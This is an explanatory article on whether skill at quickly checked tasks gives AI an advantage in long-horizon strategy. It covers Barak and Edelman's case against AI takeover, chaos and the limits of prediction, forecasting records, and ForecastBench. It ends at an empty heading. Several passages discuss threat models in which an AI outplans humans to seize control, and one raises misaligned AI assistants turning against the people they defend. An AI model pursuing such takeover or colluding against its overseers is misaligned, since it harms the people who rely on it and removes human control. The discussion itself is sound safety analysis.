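# Long-horizon strategy and short-horizon optimisation in AI systems

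## Short-horizon optimisation, long-horizon strategy and the argument that separates them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do best at work whose results people can check soon after it ends. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Companies and governments also have to make decisions, such as which market to enter or which ally to rely on, whose results may not be clear for ten years. Researchers disagree about whether skill at quickly checked work will bring skill at these longer-term decisions, and about how useful that skill would be to an AI system.

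The disagreement matters for AI safety because in many accounts of how people might lose control of advanced AI, the AI outplans them over years. If planning that far ahead brings little benefit, however intelligent the planner, those accounts are somewhat less plausible.

Short-horizon optimisation means improving a stated objective whose result someone can check soon after the work is done. Long-horizon strategy means choosing a course of action under uncertainty and among many other actors, when its worth will show only after a long time. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman drew a similar distinction in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They contrasted software developers, architects and artists, whose products people can judge on their merits, with leaders of companies and countries, whose strategies nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out.

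### Where the line falls

Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, although it involves what people would ordinarily call strategy. A game runs for dozens of moves, and a strong program may give up its queen for an attack that succeeds much later. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the outcome of a whole run of actions. But Barak and Edelman's test doesn't depend on the number of moves. Winning at chess is short-term by that test because a game is over in hours at most, the rules settle who won, and a program in training can go back to any position and try a different move.

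Bridge design is also short-horizon work if there is a trusted stand-in for the long-run result, even though it yields a single product and decades pass before anyone knows whether it lasts. Engineers can test a design's stability before anyone builds it, and developing measures of load-bearing is standard practice in the profession. Barak and Edelman concede that an AI trained against such tests might learn to satisfy them at the expense of the bridge, but they expect known techniques to deal with that, which seems plausible for bridges. Companies have no agreed equivalent of these tests. The closest is next quarter's revenue, which can rise while the company deteriorates.

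Barak and Edelman's example of a short-term goal in finance is choosing a mix of stocks today to get the highest return next week. "Short-horizon" here means that results come soon and often, even though next week's prices are very hard to predict. A manager who picks stocks weekly gets about 520 results in ten years and can learn something from them, though most are noisy, while a company with a ten-year plan to maximise its market value gets one result, and people may keep arguing about it. Barak and Edelman mention the executive Jack Welch as a case where success and failure are hard to tell apart even in hindsight.

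Their sorting by profession fails for research. A reader who commented on the essay was surprised that a scientist would classify science as work with short-term goals. The reader's example was the mathematician Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. It was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that a good software engineer needs a long-term plan early in a project to give the program the right structure. Meanwhile, many companies care mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

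The same occupation can involve both long-horizon strategy and short-horizon optimisation. A mathematician who bets years of work on one route to a theorem is engaged in long-horizon strategy, while checking a lemma along that route is short-horizon optimisation. A chief executive who trims costs before the quarterly report is also doing short-horizon optimisation.

In the comments under his essay with Edelman, Barak describes a company whose leaders may be aiming for profit ten years out. A developer at the company proposes a feature and names the metric it should improve, such as the delay in loading the website. The feature is then coded, reviewed, released (perhaps to only some users at first) and measured, and each step is evaluated within weeks. The leaders still choose the metrics and rank their importance, and Barak and Edelman suggest in the essay that the "gut feelings" of great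 chief executives are often about these choices.

An AI system could therefore take over most of the hours in a job without taking over the strategic part. Tests that sample tasks from many occupations can easily miss this. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that building ever more complex benchmarks is a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate job automation. Its example is GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks from across the American economy that OpenAI uses to evaluate its own and other models.

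Another reader, in the LessWrong thread on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubted that short-term goals and long-term strategies differ in kind. This reader wrote that AI systems can trivially set long-term strategy, and used GPT-2, an early and weak language model, to produce a national strategy for the United States that consisted of tax cuts. The example shows that the text of a strategy is easy to produce. The hard part is telling a good strategy from a bad one before the years have passed, and the definition depends on that. The reader does have a point about the difference in kind, because there is no natural break between a week and ten years, and "short" and "long" are best treated as the two ends of a scale.

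### Three things called a horizon

The word "horizon" stands for at least three different quantities in this debate, and writers slide between them.

"Horizon" can mean three things. The first is the time until the outcome is known. For a forecast, this is called the forecast horizon, and it runs from when the forecast is made to when the result is known. The second is the number of dependent steps, meaning actions that each build on the results of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning researchers use the word in this sense, as do Barak and Edelman in their essay's discussion of training. The third is the length of a task in human working time. The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) made this measure well known with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR defines an AI system's task time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given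 success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

The three come apart as soon as one writes down actual cases. The entries below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Case | Wait for the result | Dependent steps | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game of chess | hours at most | dozens of moves | hours |
| A bridge design | the time the load tests take | many | months |
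| A one-week mix of stocks | one week | one choice | an afternoon |
| A forecast of an election four years off | four years | one | an hour |
| A ten-year company plan | ten years or more | thousands of decisions | years, for many people |
| A research programme in mathematics | years or decades | many | years |

METR's own example shows how far the quantities can differ. A human specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a certain Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, but running the program and timing it shows almost immediately whether the job succeeded. A system could in principle reach a task time horizon of a month on tasks like this one without ever having waited a day for a result. Growth in the task time horizon is therefore strong evidence about short-horizon optimisation over many steps, but only indirect evidence about strategy.

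The figure also varies greatly with the required success rate. Barak notes in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) that GPT-5's time horizon falls from two hours and 17 minutes at 50% to 26 minutes at 80%. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), different conventions for timing the humans could shift the result by more than a factor of 1.25, and top engineers would have been faster than the professionals METR timed. The same note lists how well defined and how "messy" a task is among the factors that matter, and real strategy is nearly always poorly defined and messy.

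Working time also does not convert directly into a number of steps. The podcast episode *Are we there yet?* asks whether completing one ten-hour task is the same as reliably completing ten one-hour subtasks. The answer depends on how much each hour's work relies on the hour before. A long task time horizon does not guarantee usefulness on shorter work either. When the best systems could do roughly hour-long tasks half of the time, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* asked why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

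### How to score a forecast

Claims about the limits of strategy lean on claims about the limits of prediction, and researchers can measure prediction. The usual yardstick for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

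Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who knows nothing and answers 0.5 to every question scores exactly 0.25.

A score means little without a baseline forecast to compare it with. The baseline is a simple rule, such as predicting "no change" or the historical frequency. If an event has happened in 30% of past cases and continues to do so, always forecasting 0.3 gives an average score of 0.21. A forecaster whose elaborate model also scores 0.21 does no better than the baseline. Superforecasters, by contrast, are people whose forecasts have ranked among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments.

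Even a superforecaster cannot get the score down to zero, and a little algebra shows why. Let q be the best probability anyone could give with the information available at the time. A forecaster who says p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Part of a forecast's error is the forecaster's own, and more skill can reduce it to zero. The rest is irreducible uncertainty, the error that would remain even for a perfect reasoner with the same information.

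Some invented numbers illustrate this. Take a large set of yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out "yes", so that the baseline of always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose that a month ahead, the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. A perfect forecaster then scores 0.09 and beats the baseline by 0.16. Suppose that five years ahead, the evidence supports only 0.6 and 0.4. A perfect forecaster then scores 0.24 and beats the baseline by only 0.01, so all forecasters, human or machine, who do no worse than the baseline score within 0.01 of each other.

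The argument about AI and strategy relies on the pattern in these numbers. Whether the world follows that pattern, in which domains and from what horizon onward, is an empirical question.

### The essay of 2022

Barak and Edelman's essay appears to be the first full-length statement of that argument. They published it in November 2022 on Barak's blog and on LessWrong, after the organisers of the Future Fund's AI worldview competition suggested that they write it. They say the views in it are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's. Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard and now also works on OpenAI's alignment team. The two phrased their claims more confidently than they held them, and they state in a disclaimer at the top that none of it is mathematically proven.

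They expected AI to surpass human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they accepted, for the sake of argument, a future system far superior to all of today's humans across many fields. They disputed what they call the loss-of-control scenario, in which such systems pursue their own long-term goals and end up destroying much or all of humanity. In their view, that scenario requires two hypotheses to be true. First, a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. Second, in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. The second is needed because the hostile AI would have to beat the humans of its day, who will have AI tools with short-term goals.

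Most of the essay argues against that second hypothesis, using six claims. Five concern how developers build AI systems and where a system's goals come from. For example, the essay claims that developers may be able to extract short-term modules from long-term systems, and that a long-term goal will not reliably emerge from short-term training unless it correlates with the training objective. The other claim, which comes first, is about strategy itself, and holds that information-processing skill has diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens.

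The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop. Barak and Edelman grant that AI may do well at several of them, such as hacking and technology research, but they dispute the one he calls strategizing. The "three-dimensional chess" of their title is a plan too deep for people to follow. Not every step makes measurable progress, there is no compact explanation of why the plan is good, and it works only for someone who trusts it blindly to the end. They see little to no evidence that such plans help in a world this unpredictable.

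The essay counts a goal as long-term if its horizon resembles that of "take over the world", measured by time, complexity and the number of agents involved. This definition is looser than it first appears, because the three measures can vary independently. A war game with a hundred players can finish in a day, while storing wine for one's grandchildren takes decades and involves hardly any opponents. The essay's conclusion depends on goals that combine a long time span, complexity and other agents, such as running a large company or a country.

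### The argument in five premises

Put in order, with the missing steps filled in, the case runs as follows:

1. Predictability falls as the forecast horizon grows, until only a baseline forecast remains.
2. Extra ability therefore adds little at long horizons.
3. Skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to strategy.
4. Good strategy depends on long-range prediction.
5. The people who face a strategic AI will have strong short-horizon AI on their side.

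The conclusion is that a strategic AI would have little strategic advantage over those people.

There are two arguments here. The first uses premises 1, 2 and 4 to argue that strategy requires seeing far ahead, which nobody can do, so a better mind gains little advantage. The second uses only premise 3 to argue that AI systems will not learn strategic skill, whatever its value, from the kind of work that makes them strong. The difference matters when new models arrive, because a model with startling new abilities could immediately undermine the second argument but would not affect the first, which is about the world. Both arguments need premise 5, since an AI with no strategic advantage could still overwhelm people who had nothing to match its short-horizon skills.

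The essay states premises 1 and 2 outright. Barak and Edelman expect forecasting error to rise with the horizon until it levels off at what a simple rule of thumb achieves. Their main example is weather, and they think macroeconomic forecasting is similar. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied superforecasters and advises spending effort on questions that are neither nearly mechanical nor hopeless. To support premise 2, they cite the test scores of Swedish men in elite occupations, among whom chief executives scored below doctors.

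Two readers challenged premise 2. In the *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* thread, one rephrased it as the claim that humans are already close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy, so that even a planet-sized computer could not do much better as a chief executive. The reader allowed that this may be stronger than what Barak and Edelman meant, but the premise has to mean roughly this if it is to reassure anybody. On Barak's blog, another reader objected that an AI needs to find only *one* deep strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman have to rule out every one. This misreads the essay, which denies that AI would have a significant advantage on the whole but never claims that every clever plan must fail. The objection is still a fair point about safety, because an AI whose average advantage is near zero could still have one plan that wins everything.

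Premise 4 appears nowhere in the essay, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The claim that nobody can predict the world in ten years implies that nobody can be much better at ten-year strategy only if such strategy consists of predicting the world in ten years. It might consist of something else, such as accumulating resources and reacting faster than competitors. In comments on his essay with Edelman, Barak himself argues that long-term strategy should work by improving concrete metrics that people can read, and should avoid branching plans of move and counter-move. If he is right, good strategy rests mostly on predictions over weeks and months, the range where he and Edelman expect AI to be strongest. He can reply that people will have the same tools for that range, but the argument then depends on premise 5 and no longer on the limits of prediction.

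Premise 3 comes mainly from the wider debate. Barak and Edelman don't need it, because their essay assumes for the sake of argument that an AI able to devise and carry out strategies over years will exist. An early form of the premise was a standard reaction to AlphaZero and similar systems. Mind Matters (2021), drawing on a 2018 *Quanta Magazine* article, reports the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's view that games are "a very, very unusual thing", partly because both players in chess and Go can see all the pieces at all times. That explains why mastery of Go did not lead to mastery of business, but leaves open what training on work more like business would produce.

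Skill can fail to carry over even within a single game. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a chess engine with a rating of 3700, over 800 points above the human record, that misjudges some constructed positions that a human player can easily see are drawn. This example makes premise 3 less reassuring, because Stockfish still beats every human despite these weaknesses, and an AI with weaknesses in its strategic judgement might likewise win a contest for control of the future.

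Premise 5 is explicit in the essay, and later developments support it in one respect. Barak and Edelman insist that the contest that matters is between a long-term AI and humans assisted by short-term AI. They picture a firm with an AI chief executive competing against one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. A critic in the Barak and Edelman thread who disputes much else agrees that AI systems will probably have their comparative advantage in short, well-scoped decisions. The help AI can give with such decisions has since become much stronger. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, perhaps at a faster rate recently as developers start to use AI to speed up AI development.

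The phrase "on their side" is the weakest part of the argument. The same critic warns that if AI systems are widely misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what people intended, the ones meant to defend humans may join the others against them. Even a loyal assistant is no use unless the human still contributes something to the team. In chess, according to Barak and Edelman's first footnote, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They add that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero and the jump in engine strength that followed, presumably because the human would be superfluous.

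## How far ahead the world can be predicted

The argument's first premise is that predictability falls as the forecast horizon grows, until no forecast does better than a baseline. For some physical systems, researchers can derive this decline from the equations of motion. For companies, states and technologies, they have to rely on the record of past forecasts, which is limited and mixed.

### How errors grow in a chaotic system

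*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe. Chess is much harder, and computers have shown how far humans were from playing it perfectly. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. The ball's motion is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome.

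While such a difference is still small, it typically grows exponentially. If the initial measurement is off by d, the error after a time t is

d · e^(λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the growth rate, which belongs to the system and not to the forecaster. The forecast remains usable until the error reaches whatever tolerance its user can live with, so

usable horizon = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / d)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so extending it far requires enormous improvements in measurement. Errors double every 0.69/λ, and ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so a thousandfold better measurement extends the horizon by only about ten doubling times. If errors double every two days, that is about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

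The formula has no term for intelligence. A more capable forecaster can get more out of the same instruments and build a more accurate model, but these gains also extend the prediction horizon only logarithmically. AI Impacts uses this point to argue against stories in which a superintelligent AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow that ends in nanofactories killing everyone. Some link in that chain will depend on something chaotic, so no planner could foresee the whole of it. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to a planner who could keep making small corrections along the way.

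Estimating how many years ahead a chaotic system can be predicted requires a value for λ. The quantity 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time, varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts puts it at typically less than a second for chaos in neurons, and considers it unlikely to be below 100,000 years for chaos in the Earth's mantle. Measuring a system a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about seven Lyapunov times, which would be a few seconds for neurons and about 700,000 years for the mantle. People can still be predictable despite the chaos in their neurons, for example in turning up for work on Monday, because much of human behaviour either doesn't depend on the chaotic parts or depends only on their averages.

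There is no agreed value of λ for a market or an alliance. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they use "chaotic" for systems that may not meet every formal requirement, although they regard sensitivity to initial conditions as crucial. AI Impacts suspects there is some chaos in markets but thinks "anti-inductive" is probably a better description, because people look for patterns and act on what they find, which tends to destroy the patterns. This also limits prediction, but by a different mechanism. For politics and business, the error-growth formula is therefore an analogy, and nobody can use it to work out whether the usable horizon is three months or thirty years.

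### Weather

The theory fits the record best for weather. A standard score is the correlation between forecast and actual departures from seasonal norms in air pressure patterns about five kilometres up. For the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose global forecasts are among the most accurate, this correlation is roughly 98% at three days, a little over 90% at five, about 80% at seven and about 50% at ten. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reported that forecasters had been gaining about one day of lead time per decade. Each extra day took satellites and vastly faster computers, which is roughly what one would expect if lead time grows with the logarithm of the resources put into forecasting.

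Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made chaos famous, argued in 1969 that better data cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although the simple formula implies that it can. The atmosphere contains motion at every scale, from storms a thousand kilometres across down to gusts, and the small motions change faster than the large ones. An error in the gusts spoils the forecast of the cloud, then of the storm. Finer observations confine the initial error to smaller scales, but errors there grow faster, so each refinement adds less time to the forecast.

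A short calculation shows why the gains run out. Suppose errors need a time τ to spread from motions half the size of a storm to the storm itself. In one common kind of turbulence, the corresponding time shrinks by a factor of about 0.63 with each halving of size. Observing ever finer detail then gives a total horizon of

τ · (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ

The sum never exceeds 2.7τ, however many terms the forecaster adds. If τ is five days, to take an illustrative value, even near-perfect observations would allow forecasts less than two weeks ahead. Lorenz's own model gave limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The model was heavily simplified, and its conclusion holds only if small-scale motion carries enough energy, so meteorologists still argue about the exact limit. AI Impacts' statement that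 predicting the weather beyond ten days is impossible is too strong given that debate, though the usual textbook limit is only about two weeks.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week figure in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. For twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020, they used gradient descent to adjust the starting state so that the forecast fit better. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

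The main doubt is that Vonich and Hakim made these adjustments using the weather that followed, which a forecaster on the day wouldn't have. A starting state has millions of adjustable values, so the procedure may also have encoded information about the outcome in it. When they fed the improved starting states into a different model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at four days. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own biases. Another reason for suspicion is that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, as Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023. Taken at face value, such a model would imply that the atmosphere has no limit of predictability.

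The experiment doesn't rule out that better starting data could extend useful forecasts past two weeks. But whether the limit is two weeks or five barely affects the argument about strategy, because both are far shorter than a ten-year plan.

### What remains predictable after the details are lost

We can't predict whether it will rain in Oslo on 14 January ten years from now, but we can predict that it will probably be colder than in July. *On Emergence and Complexity of Ergodic Decompositions* (2019), a mathematical paper, quotes MacKay as saying that for weather "we care about individual realizations", while for climate we care about statistical averages. Mathematically, these averages depend on how often the system visits each region of its possible states, regardless of when. MacKay adds that the best-behaved forms of chaos lead to the same long-run frequencies from different starting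 points.

Melo, Santiago and Lu (2026) argue in *Learning to Emulate Chaos* that the usual training target, the squared error of the next predicted state, suits chaotic systems badly because small perturbations grow exponentially. They train models to match the system's long-run statistics instead of its exact path. Louw and Ortega (2025) note in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* that forecasts of whole distributions are far more stable than forecasts of single values.

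A forecast of the long-run frequencies is a baseline forecast in the sense used above, so these results agree with the premise about where predictability ends up. The open question is how fast it gets there, and a simple model shows how much that can vary. Take a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed average, such as a company's profit margin. Each month it keeps a share φ (phi) of its current deviation from the average and receives a random shock. After h months, a share φ^h of today's deviation is left, and that is the best available forecast. Variance goes with the square of the deviation, so the share of the future variation that today's value can explain is

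φ^(2h)

With φ = 0.9, today's value explains 81% of the variation one month ahead, 28% at six months and 8% at twelve. These percentages are a ceiling for every forecaster who has only the series to go on, because fresh shocks make up the rest. Small changes in φ move the ceiling a great deal:

| Share kept each month (φ) | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
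| 0.5 | 25% | under 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 28% | 8% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 89% | 79% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

All four rows fit the premise, since predictability falls and the forecast ends at the average. But a planner working with the last row can predict most of what matters ten years out, while one working with the first row is guessing within months. There is therefore no single answer to how far ahead the world can be predicted. Demographic structure, infrastructure and national borders tend to change more slowly than quarterly sales and poll numbers.

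*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested six statistical models on long-run annual data for ten macroeconomic variables from a range of countries. For variables that plausibly return to a stable average, the kind of model just described, which economists call an AR(1), was reasonably well calibrated at horizons of 10 and 25 years, as was a more flexible model. For variables that plausibly have no stable average, a random walk did well. A random walk takes today's value as the best guess, with a margin of error that widens over time.

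A long-range forecast can be calibrated and still have a range too wide to help anyone decide anything. Calibrated means that outcomes land inside the model's ranges about as often as they should, so a 90% range captures about nine outcomes in ten. If a variable keeps 90% of its deviation from its average each year, today's value explains 12% of the variation at 10 years and 0.5% at 25. The 25-year forecast is then practically the historical distribution, and nearly the same whatever the state of the economy today. A random walk's range widens with the square root of time. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3%, the 90% range after 25 years runs from about 25% below today's value to about 25% above it.

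Lunsford and West's result therefore fits the premise quite well, because very simple rules describe the uncertainty decades ahead reasonably well. It doesn't prove that nobody could do better, since one calibrated forecaster can give much tighter ranges than another. Finding out whether such a forecaster exists requires testing the simple rule against people who claim to know more.

### Why so few long forecasts have a score

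Such contests are rare. Luke Muehlhauser looked for them in a review for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how much it could trust forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. He found that people mostly argue about the reliability of long-range forecasts by anecdote, citing either old predictions that look prescient or famous failures.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others are precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast of 400 cities with over a million people by 2000. The sources on city populations had no figure for that exact year. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, so a hit rate of 50% could mean excellent judgement or terrible overconfidence. Almost no study recorded what a naive rule would have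 predicted at the time, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. Often nobody planned to check the results, so it is also unclear how hard the forecasters tried.

Even in clear cases, a forecast can be very good by one measure and mediocre by another. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast level was within 3% after 28 years. But the concentration was already about 327 when the forecast was made, so the predicted rise of 53 was about a quarter more than the actual rise of about 43.

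Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn little from historical exercises about how well long-range forecasting works. This weakens the case for confident long-range forecasts and equally for confident claims that forecasting is hopeless beyond a few years. Tetlock's projects came closest to what he was looking for, but most questions in the later one, the Good Judgment Project, ran for only one to six months. The earlier one included some 25-year questions, which came due in 2022.

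### Judgements made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a slightly different list of 21, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted forecasters as specialists if the subject was a substantial part of their professional work. There were four proliferation specialists in 1988, and eleven proliferation specialists and nine border specialists in 1997. The rest were highly educated generalists.

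Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear status and borders to give forecasters a reasonable chance, because both change slowly but do change. Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions resolved as a change. Most forecasters took only about an hour to finish the proliferation questions.

The team's follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, supplemented the Brier score with a measure called AUC. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

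| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years | Average Brier score, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.034 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.057 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.097 for specialists, 0.092 for generalists |

The proliferation specialists could tell future nuclear powers from other countries almost as well 25 years ahead as 5 years ahead. Averaged over both years of the survey, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance and North Korea a 72% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, compared with the generalists' 51% and 52%. They gave Taiwan 1%, against the generalists' 7%. Only 23% of the specialists' forecasts above 50% were false alarms, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on proliferation.

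The specialists' average Brier score on proliferation worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but their margin over the baseline grew from close to zero to about 0.05. The baseline always states the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance, and would have scored about 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. Almost nothing happened in five years, so specialist knowledge could hardly improve the forecasts. On borders at 25 years, the same baseline scores about 0.17 and both groups scored about 0.15, a much smaller margin.

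For slow variables, then, the form of premise 1 that the argument needs can fail. Error rose with the horizon, which fits the premise, but the forecasters still beat the baseline after 25 years, and on proliferation their advantage had grown. In Tetlock's earlier results on faster-moving subjects, by contrast, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and macroeconomic indicators only one to five years out.

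This result rests on few cases. The positive cases on proliferation are India, Pakistan and North Korea, with Pakistan and North Korea counted once for each survey. Only four specialists took part in 1988. The scale moved in steps of 0.1 and the organisers told participants to round very small probabilities down, so 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to easy questions in a calm period of history. Their projections to 50 and 100 years, in which the proliferation specialists still beat a coin flip, deserve little trust, because a coin flip is easy to beat when the correct answer is usually "no".

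The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, and the specialists still did better than the generalists. A nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the specialists had put the chance of one at 5% within ten years, against 13% for generalists, and 11% against 18% within 25 years. There was no war, so the specialists have the better score (0.01 against 0.06). If one had broken out before 2007, their score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. A record of good long-range judgement on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about rare catastrophes.

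The political scientist Daniel Treisman offered an explanation, which Tetlock and colleagues adopt in their commentary, for why expertise helps more in forecasting nuclear proliferation than border changes. A state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can list them. Borders move for reasons that differ from case to case, so knowing about Sudan helps little with Ukraine. Expertise helps most when the causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Treisman also says that the effect of economic development on democratisation is easier to forecast over long periods than short ones.

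Long horizons can even help when the question is about accumulated risk. If an event has an independent 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

Nobody can predict which year a flood will come, but someone deciding whether to build a flood barrier doesn't need to know that. They need the chance of a flood in any given year, and it is hard to know whether that chance is 1% and will stay at 1%.

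### Growth without a ceiling

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay. She argued that chaos theory's pessimistic conclusion about long-term prediction is derived for systems confined to a bounded set of possible states. In many of these systems, every initial probability distribution converges to the same fixed one, so eventually no information about the starting point is left. Wealth and technology, however, have kept growing over long periods, and although physics must eventually stop them, humanity is nowhere near that limit. Kosoy concluded that this leaves ample room for an AI to plan better than people over the long term.

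Trends can be predicted decades ahead. A forecaster in 1980 expected the world population to reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and it reached about 6.1 billion. No fixed historical average would have come close. Errors in trend forecasts still grow over time, however. If one forecaster expects an economy to grow by 2% a year and another expects 3%, the second forecaster's estimate of its size in 25 years will be 28% higher.

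Predicting a broad trend doesn't make particular events predictable. Someone who knows that computing power will keep growing still doesn't know which company will sell most of it, or in which year a government will restrict its export. A strategist who wants to beat a rival usually has to predict at least some events of this kind correctly, because the rival can see the same trend.

Barak made a similar argument in his reply to Kosoy. He split the future into a part that keeps changing but that a fairly simple rule approximates best, and a chaotic part that is just noise over the long run. He added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so simple ones should come to dominate as the horizon lengthens.

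The proliferation specialists seem a harder case for that reply, because they judged particular events and did better than both the baseline and well-informed outsiders. But Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a handful of questions would reproduce most of what the specialists knew: whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether treaties or alliances could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could make it stop. Adding up the answers takes little computing power, but it took a field of study to find the right questions, and outsiders in 1997 who didn't have them were measurably worse at predicting 25 years ahead.

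## How well AI systems forecast, and at what horizons

No AI system has a forecasting record as long as that of the human specialists who picked out future nuclear powers 25 years ahead, because AI forecasters good enough to compete with skilled people are very new. Over weeks and months, they performed nearly as well as the best human forecasters during 2026. Most of these systems combine large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with software that searches for news and merges several forecasts into one.

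The most prominent claim about how well AI systems forecast is the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The claim is narrower than it sounds because of how the institute scores forecasts.

### How ForecastBench works

The institute runs ForecastBench, which it calls the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from time series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. The horizons range from a week to ten years.

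Raw Brier scores would be misleading, because different forecasters answer different questions and some questions are much easier than others. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains the correction for market questions. The institute uses the market's own error as the measure of difficulty:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

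The formula uses the market price on the day the forecast is due. Suppose the price is 0.7, a forecaster says 0.8, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market, and zero means they were equally accurate. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how accurately the participating forecasters answered them.

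Published scores use a scale called the Brier Index, on which always answering 0.5 earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. To calculate a forecaster's index, the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. Between April and August 2026 the pool of market questions became harder, which lowered everyone's index. The superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

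### The parity claim and its critics

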